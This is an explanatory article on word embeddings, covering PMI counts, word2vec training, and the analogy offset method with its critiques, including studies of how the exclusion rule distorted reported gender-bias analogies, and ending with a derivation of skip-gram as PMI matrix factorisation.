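# Interpreting Word Embeddings, and What Later Interpretability Research Took from It

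## What is a word embedding?

A word embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word. A program learns the numbers from a large body of text, so that words with similar uses get similar lists. Each list is a vector, a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries, usually between 50 and 1,000. Search engines, translation systems and text classifiers have all used word embeddings, because they allow what a classifier has learned about *spinach* to apply to *chard* as well.

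The numbers in a word vector have no labels. Nobody chooses in advance which entry will record, say, whether a word names an animal, and after training nobody can tell by looking at an entry what it records, if anything. Since Google researchers released word2vec in 2013, people have devised many ways to find meaning in these vectors, such as doing arithmetic with them, looking for a direction that separates male from female words, and rewriting each vector as a sum of a few more readable parts. Researchers now use much the same mathematics to study the insides of large language models. To judge how much the two bodies of work share, readers need to know what a word vector contains, and that explanation starts with counting.

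### From contexts to counts

Word embeddings are based on the distributional hypothesis, the idea that words that appear in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. Linguists such as Martin Joos, Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth formulated it in the 1950s, after noticing that synonyms like *oculist* and *eye-doctor* appear near the same words. In *Embeddings*, a chapter of their textbook on language processing, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) illustrate the hypothesis with *ongchoi*, a word few English readers know. A reader who sees it near *garlic*, *rice* and *salty*, words that also appear near *spinach* and *chard*, can guess that it names a leafy green.

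To turn this into numbers, a program can slide a window over the text, say four words to either side of each word, and count how often every other word falls inside it. Two words that fall within the same window co-occur. *Pointwise Mutual Information (PMI)*, an appendix to the same textbook, gives these counts from Wikipedia for four words and five context words:

| | computer | data | result | pie | sugar | total |
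|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cherry | 2 | 8 | 9 | 442 | 25 | 486 |
| strawberry | 0 | 0 | 1 | 60 | 19 | 80 |
| digital | 1,670 | 1,683 | 85 | 5 | 4 | 3,447 |
| information | 3,325 | 3,982 | 378 | 5 | 13 | 7,703 |
| total | 4,997 | 5,673 | 473 | 512 | 61 | 11,716 |

Each row, without its total, is already a word vector. A full table has a column for every word in the vocabulary, often 10,000 to 50,000 columns, and most of its cells are zero.

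Raw counts favour common words, which co-occur with nearly everything. The usual remedy is pointwise mutual information (PMI), the logarithm of how much more often two words co-occur than they would by chance:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(w,c) = \log_2 \frac{P(w,c)}{P(w)\,P(c)}$$

If we treat the table as all the text there is, *cherry* and *pie* account for 442 of the 11,716 co-occurrences, a share of 0.0377. The *cherry* row has a share of 0.0415 and the *pie* column a share of 0.0437. If the two words occurred independently, the pair's share would be the product of the row and column shares, 0.0018, or about 21 co-occurrences. The real count is 20.8 times as large, and the base-2 logarithm of 20.8 is 4.38.

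*Information* and *data* co-occur nine times as often as *cherry* and *pie*, but their PMI is only 0.09, because chance would produce about 3,730 of their 3,982 co-occurrences. *Cherry* and *computer* have a PMI of −6.7. Practitioners often replace negative values with zero, because it takes an enormous amount of text to establish that two rare words co-occur less often than chance would predict. PMI is also biased toward very rare words, which tend to get very high values.

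Long rows like these have separate columns for *car* and *automobile*, so they miss the similarity between a word that appears near one and a word that appears near the other. Latent semantic analysis, which Deerwester and colleagues developed from 1988 on, addresses this by compression. It starts from a table of words against documents, reweights the counts and applies singular value decomposition, a standard algorithm that finds and ranks the directions along which the table varies most. Keeping the first 300 directions gives each word a vector of 300 numbers, nearly all nonzero, and no other table built from 300 directions is closer to the original in squared error. The term "embedding" seems to come from the same researchers, who used it for the mapping from long vectors to short ones. Later writers applied it to the short vectors themselves.

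### How word2vec learns its vectors

Word2vec learns short vectors through a prediction task. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) introduced its skip-gram model, in which a program goes through the text and uses each word to predict the words around it. In its basic form, the prediction uses a softmax, which exponentiates the candidate word's score and divides the result by the sum of the exponentiated scores for every word in the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 100,000 to 10 million words, computing that sum at every step is too slow. *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, 2013) therefore replaced the softmax with negative sampling, an easier task in which the program judges whether a pair of words came from the text or from a random draw.

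Every word has two vectors, a target vector for when it is in the middle of the window and a context vector for when it appears near another word. The original papers don't explain why, but *word2vec Explained* (Goldberg and Levy, 2014) offers a reason. The word *dog* seldom appears near another *dog*, so the score for that pair should be low. The score is the dot product of the two vectors, calculated by multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results. If *dog* had the same vector in both roles, this score would be the vector's squared length, which can't be negative, so a single vector could not represent how rarely *dog* appears near itself.

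For one real pair and *k* random ones, training lowers this loss:

$$L = -\Big[\log \sigma(c_{pos}\cdot w) + \sum_{i=1}^{k} \log \sigma(-c_{neg_i}\cdot w)\Big], \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here *w* is the target vector of the word in the middle of the window, $c_{pos}$ is the context vector of a word that appeared near it, and each $c_{neg_i}$ is the context vector of a randomly drawn noise word. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so σ(c·w) is the estimated probability that the pair is real. The loss is small when that probability is high for the real pair and low for the noise pairs.

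Mikolov and colleagues found that 5 to 20 noise words were useful for small training sets and 2 to 5 were enough for large ones. They drew noise words in proportion to their frequency raised to the power 3/4, an exponent they chose by trial. This makes rare words somewhat more likely to be drawn than they would be in proportion to frequency alone. Goldberg and Levy point out that without noise words, the task would have a useless solution in which all words have the same vector, with a dot product of about 40, and every pair gets a probability of nearly 1 of being real.

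In one training update, the program reaches the phrase *apricot jam* and draws two noise words, *matrix* and *Tolstoy*. It computes the dot product of *apricot*'s target vector with *jam*'s context vector and applies σ. If the result is 0.3 and the right answer is 1, the error is 0.7, and the program adds a small multiple of *jam*'s vector, proportional to this error, to *apricot*'s vector. The right answer for a noise word is 0, so if σ gives 0.4 for *matrix*, the program subtracts a small multiple of *matrix*'s vector, proportional to 0.4, and likewise for *Tolstoy*. It also moves *jam*'s context vector toward *apricot*'s target vector and the noise words' context vectors away from it. The program then goes on to the next pair, and its steps shrink as its estimates improve.

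Two words can end up with similar vectors without ever appearing together. *Said* and *wrote* rarely appear side by side, but training moves their vectors closer because they share neighbours. Goldberg and Levy called this explanation "very hand-wavy" and said they did not really know why the method produces good vectors. They partly answered the question the same year in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, which proved that the ideal solution of the skip-gram task is a table of PMI values minus a constant. After training, most users keep only the target vectors, though some add each word's two vectors together.

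GloVe (Pennington, Socher and Manning, 2014), the other widely used method of the period, first counts how often each pair of words appears close together in the text. It then fits the vectors so that the dot product of a word and a context word, plus a constant for each, is close to the logarithm of their count. The fit is weighted to keep very rare and very frequent pairs from dominating. Word2vec instead learns from one window of text at a time and never builds a table of counts.

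Both methods give a word the same vector wherever it occurs, which is why the term for their product is a static word vector.

### Similarity, and why single coordinates are mute

The dot product is a poor measure of likeness between words because it grows with the length of the vectors, and in a count table frequent words have long ones. The standard measure divides the lengths out. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

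$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a\cdot b}{|a|\,|b|}$$

The cosine of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Jurafsky and Martin use the *pie*, *data* and *computer* columns of the table above to compute a cosine of 0.996 for *digital* and *information*, and 0.018 for *cherry* and *information*.

Each coordinate in a count table has a plain meaning. The fourth entry for *cherry* is the number of times *pie* appeared near it. In the 1950s, the psychologist Charles Osgood and colleagues also used readable coordinates, describing words by ratings for pleasantness, intensity and degree of control. On such scales, *heartbreak* scores 2.5, 5.7 and 3.6. The entries of a word2vec vector don't have plain meanings like these because of the loss function used to train it.

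The loss contains the vectors only inside dot products, and a rotation of the whole space leaves every dot product as it was. In symbols, a rotation matrix *R* satisfies $R^{T}R = I$, so

$$(Rw)\cdot(Rc) = w^{T}R^{T}R\,c = w\cdot c.$$

Lengths also stay the same, because a vector's length is the square root of its dot product with itself, and so do all cosines and distances. In an invented example, the vector for *cat* is (3, 4) and the vector for *dog* is (4, 3). Their dot product is 24, both have length 5, and their cosine is 0.96. Rotating the plane 45 degrees counterclockwise changes them to roughly (−0.71, 4.95) and (0.71, 4.95), and their cosine is still 0.96. But their first coordinates now have opposite signs, so they no longer suggest a shared meaning such as "animal", as they might have when both were well above zero.

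A set of word2vec vectors is thus one of infinitely many that fit the text equally well, and the loss does not favour sets whose axes a person could name. Some methods do single out particular axes, such as singular value decomposition, which orders them by how much of the variation each one captures. But an axis that captures a lot of variation need not correspond to any concept. In word2vec, any meaning the vectors hold must lie in the relations between them, or along directions that may involve all the coordinates.

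### Lists of neighbours and flat pictures

The first methods for examining word vectors used only such relations. To list a word's nearest neighbours, a program computes the cosine between that word's vector and every other vector in the vocabulary, then sorts the results. For *frog*, one set of GloVe vectors gives *frogs*, *toad*, *litoria*, *leptodactylidae*, *rana*, *lizard* and *eleutherodactylus*, four of which are scientific names for groups of frogs. Mikolov and colleagues remarked that earlier papers typically printed a table of neighbours and relied on intuition to judge it. They thought this was a weak test, since it is easy to show that *France* is similar to *Italy*.

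Mikolov and colleagues still compared neighbours in their second 2013 paper, this time for rare words across several published sets of vectors. For *graffiti*, their own vectors gave *spray paint*, the misspelling *grafitti* and *taggers*, while an older set by Collobert and Weston gave *cheesecake*, *gossip* and *dioramas*. The contrast is striking, but it is weak evidence for the skip-gram method itself, because their vectors were trained on about 30 billion words, a hundred to a thousand times more than was typical before. They acknowledged that the extra data explained part of the gain. Another of their tables does show an effect of the training method. The nearest phrase to *Alan Bean*, the astronaut, was *moonwalker* with one training shortcut and *Rebbeca Naomi* with another.

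A word's neighbours also depend on settings that have little to do with meaning, such as the size of the context window. Jurafsky and Martin cite an experiment in which a window of two words on each side put *Hogwarts*, the school in the Harry Potter books, near other fictional schools such as *Sunnydale*. A window of five put it near *Dumbledore* and *Malfoy*. The narrow window grouped things of the same kind, while the wide one grouped things on the same topic. Goldberg and Levy found in the word2vec code that it can widen the window automatically, because it deletes many of the most frequent words before forming the windows, which then reach words further away in the original text. The starting vectors and the noise words are also random, so two runs on the same text can produce different neighbours.

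The other early tool was plotting the vectors in two dimensions. Principal component analysis does this by finding the two perpendicular directions along which the points spread out most and keeping only the points' positions along those directions. Mikolov and colleagues used it to plot 1,000-dimensional vectors for countries and their capitals. They presented the plot as a sign that training had organised the concepts with no instruction about what a capital is. A later method, t-SNE, uses a nonlinear mapping, so that close neighbours tend to stay close in the plot. In a t-SNE plot by Jurafsky and Martin, *honey*, *candy*, *juice* and *chocolate* appear near *sweet*.

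A flat plot cannot preserve all the distances between word vectors. At most three points on a plane can be equally far from one another, while a space of 1,000 dimensions has room for 1,001. If four words are equally far apart in the original space, any flat plot must place some pair closer than another. A viewer will naturally read the closer pair as more alike in meaning, even though their vectors are no closer than the others.

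### From word vectors to language models

A static embedding gives each word one vector for all its senses, so *mouse* the rodent and *mouse* the computer device share a vector. Large language models do not have this limit. Nearly all of them are transformers, neural networks that process text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model first looks up each token's vector in a learned table. As in word2vec, this vector is the same in every sentence.

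The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. In each layer, an operation called attention adds to each token's vector a weighted mixture of information from other tokens, in most of these models only earlier ones. A small network then transforms each vector separately. After a few layers, the vector at *mouse* differs depending on whether *cheese* or *keyboard* came before it. A vector computed this way for a word in a particular sentence is called a contextual representation. The numbers a network computes internally while processing an input are its activations, so a contextual representation is a set of activations at one position in the text.

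At the last layer, the model scores every possible next token by taking the dot product of the final vector and a vector for that token, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The plain version of skip-gram predicts in the same way, but this model does much more computation between the embedding table and the prediction. A word2vec table has one row per word, so a researcher can search all of it. There is no complete list of contextual representations to search, because each new sentence produces more of them at every layer. A researcher who wants a word's neighbours must therefore first decide which sentences to collect them from.

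## What do word analogies show about word vectors?

A list of neighbours shows that *king* and *queen* are alike, but not how they differ. Subtracting one vector from the other, entry by entry, gives their difference, called a vector offset. If every singular noun differed from its plural by nearly the same offset, the space would represent the relation as well as the words. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) reported in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations* that many relations behave this way, though later tests support a weaker claim. Their finding that *king* minus *man* plus *woman* is close to *queen* became the standard example used to promote word embeddings.

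### The offset method

The method answers questions of the form "$a$ is to $a^*$ as $b$ is to what?" It scales every vector to length 1, subtracts the vector for $a$ from the vector for $b$, adds the vector for $a^*$, and returns the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the result:

$$b^* = \arg\max_{x}\ \cos(x,\; b - a + a^*)$$

In an invented space of three dimensions, let *man* be (0, 0.6, 0.8), *woman* (0, −0.6, 0.8), *king* (0.8, 0.6, 0) and *queen* (0.8, −0.6, 0), all of length 1. For "man is to woman as king is to what?", the program computes

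$$(0.8, 0.6, 0) - (0, 0.6, 0.8) + (0, -0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, -0.6, 0).$$

This vector has a cosine of 1 with *queen*, 0.36 with *woman* and 0.28 with *king*, so the answer is *queen*. With real vectors, the sum never matches a word exactly, so the program picks the word whose vector is closest in angle. Most programs also exclude the three question words from the possible answers.

The vectors in this paper came from the input weights of a recurrent language model rather than from word2vec. This is an older kind of neural network that reads text one word at a time, keeps a running summary of the sentence and predicts the next word. Each word enters the network as a long list of zeros with a single 1. Multiplying the input weights by that list picks out one column of numbers, which is the word's vector.

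For their main test, Mikolov and colleagues generated 8,000 grammatical questions from frequent adjectives, nouns and verbs, such as "see is to saw as return is to what?" Their best vectors, which combined vectors from several recurrent networks into 1,600 dimensions, scored 39.6%. The best latent semantic analysis vectors from the same 320 million words of broadcast news scored 16.5%, and guessing would score a small fraction of 1%. Part of the gap between the two methods is due to size, because the latent semantic analysis vectors had only 320 dimensions, and recurrent vectors of that size scored 28.5%. None of the questions concerned gender, so the score is not evidence about analogies such as "man is to woman as king is to queen."

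Another test covered 69 relations of meaning from a 2012 research competition. A program had to rank word pairs by how well they fit a relation, for example by scoring how closely *dish : bowl* resembles *clothing : shirt*. The recurrent vectors reached a rank correlation of 0.275 with the reference ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement. The previous best system had reached 0.230. Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, found through their own experiments and correspondence with the team that this result came from a different formula, $\cos(b^*-b,\ a^*-a)$, which compares the directions of the two offsets and ignores how close the words are to one another.

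The idea that an analogy is a parallelogram, with the four words at its corners, dates from 1973. *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy* (Chen, Peterson and Griffiths, 2017) recounts how Rumelhart and Abrahamson proposed it and tried it on animal names, using multidimensional scaling, which positions items so that the distances between them match how dissimilar they are. It worked for that small domain, but few people took it further until word embeddings supplied vectors for a whole vocabulary.

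### A sum of three similarities

Levy and Goldberg made the method less puzzling by expanding the formula. The dot product of a word with a sum is the sum of the separate dot products, and the length of $b-a+a^*$ is the same for every candidate. For vectors of length 1, the method therefore always picks the same word as

$$\arg\max_{x}\ \big[\cos(x,b) - \cos(x,a) + \cos(x,a^*)\big].$$

In other words, it looks for something similar to *king*, similar to *woman* and unlike *man*. A candidate can win on one of these similarities alone, as it does when the question is "London is to England as Baghdad is to what?" Levy and Goldberg give these figures for count vectors:

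| Candidate | Cosine with *England* | Cosine with *London* | Cosine with *Baghdad* | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Mosul* | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.244 | 0.244 | 0.236 |
| *Iraq* | 0.049 | 0.038 | 0.206 | 0.217 | 0.259 |

*Mosul*, a large Iraqi city, wins the sum because it is so close to *Baghdad*. The last column shows a multiplicative version that Levy and Goldberg proposed instead:

$$\frac{\cos(x,b)\,\cos(x,a^*)}{\cos(x,a)+0.001}$$

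Multiplying the similarities makes the ratios between them matter. *Iraq* is 58% more similar to *England* than *Mosul* is, while *Mosul* is only 18% more similar to *Baghdad* than *Iraq* is, and *Iraq* gets the higher score.

They then compared word2vec with sparse count vectors, which had one coordinate for each combination of context word and position. Each coordinate held a PMI value, with negative values set to zero. They built both kinds of vector from the same 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia and tested them on the 8,000 grammatical questions and the Google analogy set, which Google's researchers had released with word2vec. That set has 19,544 questions in 14 categories, roughly a quarter of them about capitals.

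| Vectors | Formula | Grammatical questions | Google set |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | sum | 54.0% | 62.7% |
| word2vec | product | 59.1% | 66.7% |
| counts | sum | 29.0% | 45.1% |
| counts | product | 56.8% | 68.2% |

With the better formula, count vectors do about as well as word2vec. The relations are therefore already in the co-occurrence statistics, and word2vec preserves them in only 600 numbers per word. Count vectors also show which contexts two words share. When Levy and Goldberg multiplied the vectors for *queen* and *king* entry by entry, the highest-scoring contexts included *uncrowned*, *majesty* and the names of several royals.

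The wrong answers followed a pattern too. The word2vec vectors wrongly gave *Fresno* as the answer to 82 questions about which state a city is in, and repeated answers like this made up 39% of their errors. On verb questions, they gave the right verb in the wrong form more than ten times as often as the wrong verb in the right form. When Levy and Goldberg ranked candidates by offset direction alone, word2vec's scores fell to 9% on the grammatical questions and 15% on the Google set. For "*man* is to *woman* as *king* is to what?", this formula tends to find feminine words unrelated to royalty. Much of the original accuracy evidently came from choosing words close to those in the question.

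### How much of the score needs the offset?

In *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, Linzen (2016) compared the offset method with baselines that leave out part of the question. He tested them on the Google set, using three sets of skip-gram vectors with different context window sizes. One baseline drops $a$ and looks for the word closest to $a^*+b$. Another ignores the example pair and returns the nearest neighbour of $b$. Like the standard method, all the baselines exclude the question words from the possible answers.

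| Method | Window of 2 | Window of 5 | Window of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full offset method | 53% | 60% | 58% |
| Word closest to $a^*+b$ | 12% | 31% | 32% |
| Nearest neighbour of $b$ | 11% | 24% | 25% |

The scores behind these averages differ widely between categories. For plurals, with the window of 5, choosing the singular word's nearest neighbour gave the right answer 70% of the time. Subtracting the singular-to-plural offset instead of adding it was still right 45% of the time. A high score on plurals therefore mostly shows that singular and plural forms, such as *banana* and *bananas*, have similar vectors.

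Linzen also reversed the questions, and accuracy fell by 11 percentage points on average. If *debug* and *debugging* differed by a consistent offset, going from *debugging* to *debug* should be just as easy as the reverse, because only the offset's sign changes. For common capitals, accuracy fell from 90% when the answer was the country to 53% when it was the capital. For American cities and states, it fell from 69% when the answer was the state to 17% when it was the city, plausibly because many cities share a state, so no single offset can lead from the state to the right city. Across categories, the changes closely tracked those of the nearest-neighbour baseline (a correlation of 0.72), which does not use the offset.

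The most damaging result came from letting the program return any word, including those in the question. In 93% of cases it returned $b$, which is *king* in *king* minus *man* plus *woman*, and in another 5% it returned $a^*$, which is *woman*.

Even so, the offset method beat every baseline in every category, often by a wide margin. The vectors trained with the narrowest window had the lowest overall score but the largest lead over the baselines, and Linzen took them to be the best evidence for consistent offsets. The offset helps pick out the right word from among the neighbours of $b$, but the word closest to the sum is usually still $b$ itself.

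Why it isn't strong enough is a matter of dispute. Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, and Schluter (2018), in *The word analogy testing caveat*, suggested that $a$ and $a^*$ are often so similar that their difference is close to zero, and adding it changes little. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, measured the offsets and found that they are about as long as the word vectors themselves. On their account, the trouble is direction. Write $o_a$ for $a^*-a$ and $o_b$ for $b^*-b$. With vectors of length 1, the right answer beats $b$ only if

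$$o_a\cdot o_b \;>\; 1-\cos(b,b^*).$$

The right-hand side equals half the squared length of $o_b$. If the two offsets are equally long, the cosine between them must therefore exceed 0.5, an angle of less than 60 degrees. For grammatical inflections in word2vec, the average cosine is about 0.3. Offsets can be quite similar and still not meet the condition.

### The exclusion rule and the sexist doctor

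The ban on returning question words did the most harm in work on social bias. Bolukbasi and colleagues put the analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker" into the title of a 2016 paper, and "man is to doctor as woman is to nurse" became a stock example of prejudice in word vectors. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, pointed out that the usual programs could not have answered *doctor* or *computer programmer*, because both words are in the question. They removed the ban and ran the queries again on Google's news vectors:

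| Question | With the ban | Without the ban |
|---|---|---|
| man : doctor, woman : ? | *gynecologist* | *doctor* |
| he : doctor, she : ? | *nurse* | *doctor* |
| man : computer programmer, woman : ? | *homemaker* | *computer programmer* |

Removing the ban on answering with a word from the question also cut accuracy on the Google set from 74% to 21%, so the method depends on the ban for most of its accuracy. The ban does little harm when a question has one correct answer that differs from the question words, but it does a lot of harm when the unbiased answer is one of those words.

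*Doctor* in the right-hand column doesn't show that the vectors are fair, however. Linzen's result suggests that an unrestricted program will return $b$ for almost any question, biased or not, so the query is uninformative either way. Nissim and colleagues stress that word vectors do contain human biases and that other methods measure them better.

Nissim and colleagues also showed how much freedom a researcher has in choosing what to report. Bolukbasi and colleagues had used their own formula, which limits how far apart the two words of a pair may be. By varying that limit and the size of the vocabulary, Nissim and colleagues got *doctors*, *nurse*, *midwife*, *gynecologist* and *woman* as answers to the same question. In a 2019 paper on racial and religious bias, Manzini and colleagues accidentally asked some questions backwards and still found answers that looked biased. They corrected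 the mistake in later versions, but picked some answers from far down the list. When Nissim and colleagues reran one of these questions on the same vectors, the answer in the paper ranked 7,172nd on average.

### Harder relations

The Google set favours the method. *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings* (Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka, 2016) introduced a broader one, the Bigger Analogy Test Set. It has 40 relations with 50 word pairs each, in four equal groups: inflections (*student : students*), word formation (*home : homeless*), encyclopaedic knowledge (*Athens : Greece*) and dictionary relations such as synonyms (*sofa : couch*). GloVe vectors had scored 75% on the Google set, but according to Rogers and colleagues, even the best GloVe vectors scored under 30% on the new one.

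Rogers and colleagues used the new set to test when the method succeeds. For both GloVe and word2vec, accuracy was higher when the answer's vector was closer to those of the question words. This favours inflections over pairs such as *govern* and *government*, since the forms of a word occur in similar contexts. No vector space can put every word close to all its related words, because each word has very many relations.

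One of their examples holds the distance fixed and varies only the offset. They tried to get from *marry* to *remarry* using ten example pairs, all of which add the prefix *re-*. Only *apply : reapply* gave the right answer. *Invest : reinvest* gave *marries*, *discover : rediscover* gave *marrying*, and *acquire : reacquire* gave *fiancée*. The margins were often tiny. With *invest : reinvest*, *marries* had a cosine of 0.59 and *remarry* 0.57. The offsets differed enough to change the answer, even though all ten pairs follow the same regular rule of English.

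Word vectors can still encode a relation when a single offset fails to recover it. Rogers and colleagues also tried a method that trains a classifier on many examples of the target class, such as *sister*, *wife* and *woman*, and then looks for a word that is close to *king* and belongs to that class. It scored far higher than the offset method and did just as well when the question words were allowed as answers. But the method needs the answers to form a coherent class, and the synonyms of arbitrary words do not form one.

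Some questions also have no single right answer. For "trout is to river as lion is to what?", a person might reasonably answer *den*, *savanna* or *zoo*. For other questions, the exclusion rule prevents the program from giving the right answer. It can't answer *white* to "snow is to white as sugar is to what?" because *white* is in the question.

### Do offsets match human judgement?

If people see relations as matters of degree, a fairer test is whether offsets agree with their ratings. Chen and colleagues had people rate, from 1 to 7, how similar the relations in two word pairs were, and collected at least ten usable ratings for each of 6,200 comparisons. They correlated the ratings with the cosine between the offsets in word2vec and GloVe. The match was best for relations between an agent and an instrument, such as *soldier : gun*, or between an action and its object, and absent for synonyms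 and opposites. The failure on synonyms makes sense because pairs such as *car* and *auto* or *sofa* and *couch* should have short offsets, and the direction of a short offset is close to arbitrary.

Two further experiments tested properties that hold in any vector space. The cosine between two offsets is the same in either order, but people's ratings of how similar two relations are sometimes depended on the order. They rated the similarity 4.76 on average when they saw *angry : smile* before *exhausted : run*, and 2.36 in the opposite order. Chen and colleagues suggest that people who see the first order think of what an angry or exhausted person does not want to do, while people who see the second think of running as a cause of exhaustion. Order had a statistically significant effect in 77 of 500 comparisons, where chance would produce about 25.

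Distances in a vector space also obey the triangle inequality: if one point is near a second and the second is near a third, the first cannot be very far from the third. People's judgments of analogies can violate this. They rated *nurse : patient* and *mother : baby* as a good analogy, and also *mother : baby* and *frog : tadpole*, but not *nurse : patient* and *frog : tadpole*. Across twelve such triples, the good analogies had an average rating of about 5.4 and the poor ones 3.0. Better training cannot remove this mismatch as long as analogies are scored by the distance or cosine between fixed offsets. The mismatch is evidence against the parallelogram as a theory of human analogy, but much weaker evidence against the idea that the vectors contain relations.

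### Are true pairs more parallel than shuffled ones?

Schluter raised a more basic doubt. Training groups words that occur in similar contexts, so *Dane*, *Frenchman* and *Spaniard* end up together, as do *Danish*, *French* and *Spanish*. But this grouping does not require *Dane* to have the same position relative to *Danish* as *Frenchman* has to *French*. Swapping the vectors for *Dane* and *Frenchman* would leave the average similarity within each group unchanged, though the analogies would no longer hold.

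This is sound as an argument about grouping. But word2vec's loss depends on which particular words occur together, so a swap that moved *Dane* away from its own contexts would normally raise the loss. We have to measure real vectors to find out whether they keep the right pairs aligned.

Plots cannot settle whether pairs of related words differ by similar vectors. Schluter notes that principal component analysis of two separate clusters, such as countries and capitals, tends to project them onto a plane that cuts through both. Lines drawn from countries to capitals then look roughly parallel even when the pairs are mismatched. The well-known 2013 plot of countries and their capitals is open to this objection.

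Fournier and colleagues turned the shuffling idea into a measurement. For each relation in the Bigger Analogy Test Set, they computed the cosine between every two offsets. They then re-paired the words at random, so that *France* might go with *Beijing*, and computed the cosines again, 50 times over. Their pairing consistency score is the chance that a cosine from the true pairs exceeds one from the shuffled pairs. A score of 0.5 means that the correct pairing makes no difference, and 1 means that it always does. The results for word2vec were:

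| Relations | Analogy accuracy | Mean cosine, true pairs | Mean cosine, shuffled pairs | Pairing consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflections | 68.6% | 0.295 | 0.111 | 0.851 |
| Word formation | 15.8% | 0.156 | 0.088 | 0.679 |
| Encyclopaedic | 19.8% | 0.198 | 0.170 | 0.559 |
| Dictionary | 6.3% | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.539 |

Inflections clearly pass the shuffling test. Their offsets are far from identical, but they are much more alike than those of shuffled pairs, so word2vec represents these relations partly as directions. The encyclopaedic relations, which supplied some of the most quoted analogies, barely pass, because most of the agreement between their offsets remains when the words are paired wrongly. That agreement reflects the distance between two classes of words, such as countries and capitals, and has little to do with which capital belongs to which country. Pairs from deliberately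 mismatched categories had even more parallel offsets, with a mean cosine of 0.260.

Analogy accuracy can also rank sets of vectors in the wrong order. Numberbatch, which combines text with a database of general knowledge, scored only 36% on the inflection questions, about half of word2vec's score. Yet its pairing consistency on the same relations was 0.924, the highest of the six sets that Fournier and colleagues compared.

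## Why does vector arithmetic work on words?

Word2vec learns to tell real pairs of neighbouring words from random pairs. Nothing in this task refers to analogies, yet the offset from *jump* to *jumped* is partly parallel to the offset from *walk* to *walked*. Researchers have offered several explanations since 2014, most of which build on a proof by Levy and Goldberg about the dot products that this training task favours.

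### Skip-gram as a factorised table

Consider one word *w*, one context word *c* and their dot product $x = w\cdot c$. Let $\#(w,c)$ be the number of times the two occur as a real pair, $\#(w)$ and $\#(c)$ the number of real pairs that contain each, and $|D|$ the number of real pairs in the whole text. The program draws *k* noise words for every real pair. If it draws them in proportion to their frequency, it will draw *c* as a noise word for *w* about $k\,\#(w)\,\#(c)/|D|$ times. The part of the training loss that depends on *x* is then

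$$L(x) = -\#(w,c)\log\sigma(x) \;-\; k\,\frac{\#(w)\,\#(c)}{|D|}\log\sigma(-x).$$

The loss is lowest where its slope is zero:

$$-\#(w,c)\,\sigma(-x) + k\,\frac{\#(w)\,\#(c)}{|D|}\,\sigma(x) = 0.$$

Since $\sigma(x)/\sigma(-x) = e^x$, this gives

$$e^{x} = \frac{\#(w,c)\,|D|}{\#(w)\,\#(c)}\cdot\frac{1}{k}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad w\cdot c = \mathrm{PMI}(w,c) - \log k.$$

In the small table of counts near the start of the report, *cherry* and *pie* form 442 real pairs, while chance would produce about 21. With five noise words per real pair, they would also appear as a noise pair about 106 times. The program's best possible estimate of the probability that the pair is real is therefore 442/(442 + 106), or 0.81. The dot product that produces this probability is 1.43, which equals the pair's PMI (3.04) minus log 5 (1.61), using natural logarithms.

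Every pair of words has a target like this, so the targets fill a table with a row for each word and a column for each context word. Training adjusts the word vectors and context vectors to make their dot products reproduce the table, a process called matrix factorisation.

The derivation lets each dot product take its best value regardless of the others. In general, that requires about as many dimensions as there are words in the vocabulary. Levy and Goldberg's Wikipedia vocabulary had 189,533 words, so the table had nearly 36 billion cells, while two sets of 500-dimensional vectors contain only 190 million numbers. Most dot products must therefore differ from their best values. The loss weights errors on frequent pairs more heavily, so those pairs get the better fit. For pairs that never occur together, the best value is minus infinity, which the dot product of two finite vectors cannot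 equal.

Levy and Goldberg's proof identifies the table that word2vec approximates, but not which approximation it finds. When they trained vectors with 1,000 dimensions, the training objective ended 6% to 7% away from its best possible value. With 100 dimensions and five noise words, it ended 39% away. They also compressed a PMI table directly with singular value decomposition, after subtracting log *k* and setting negative values to zero. These vectors did at least as well as word2vec on word similarity but worse on analogies. Levy and Goldberg suspected that word2vec did better on analogies because it gives extra weight to frequent pairs.

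### Offsets as probability ratios

If the factorisation were exact, an offset would have a plain meaning. Its dot product with any context vector is

$$(a^*-a)\cdot c = \mathrm{PMI}(a^*,c)-\mathrm{PMI}(a,c) = \log\frac{p(c\mid a^*)}{p(c\mid a)},$$

because log *k* and the frequency of *c* cancel. The offset from *man* to *woman* thus records, for every context word, how much more often that word appears near *woman* than near *man*. Two offsets are equal when these ratios agree for every context word.

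Pennington and colleagues had conjectured as much when they designed GloVe. On their account, the king and queen analogy works because, for every context word *c*,

$$\frac{p(c\mid queen)}{p(c\mid king)} \approx \frac{p(c\mid woman)}{p(c\mid man)}.$$

Both sides should be near 1 for words such as *food*, above 1 for *she* and *Elizabeth*, and below 1 for *he* and *Henry*. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2018), in *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies*, proved the conjecture for skip-gram, with exact rather than approximate equality. They assume that the factorisation is exact and that the context vectors span the whole space.

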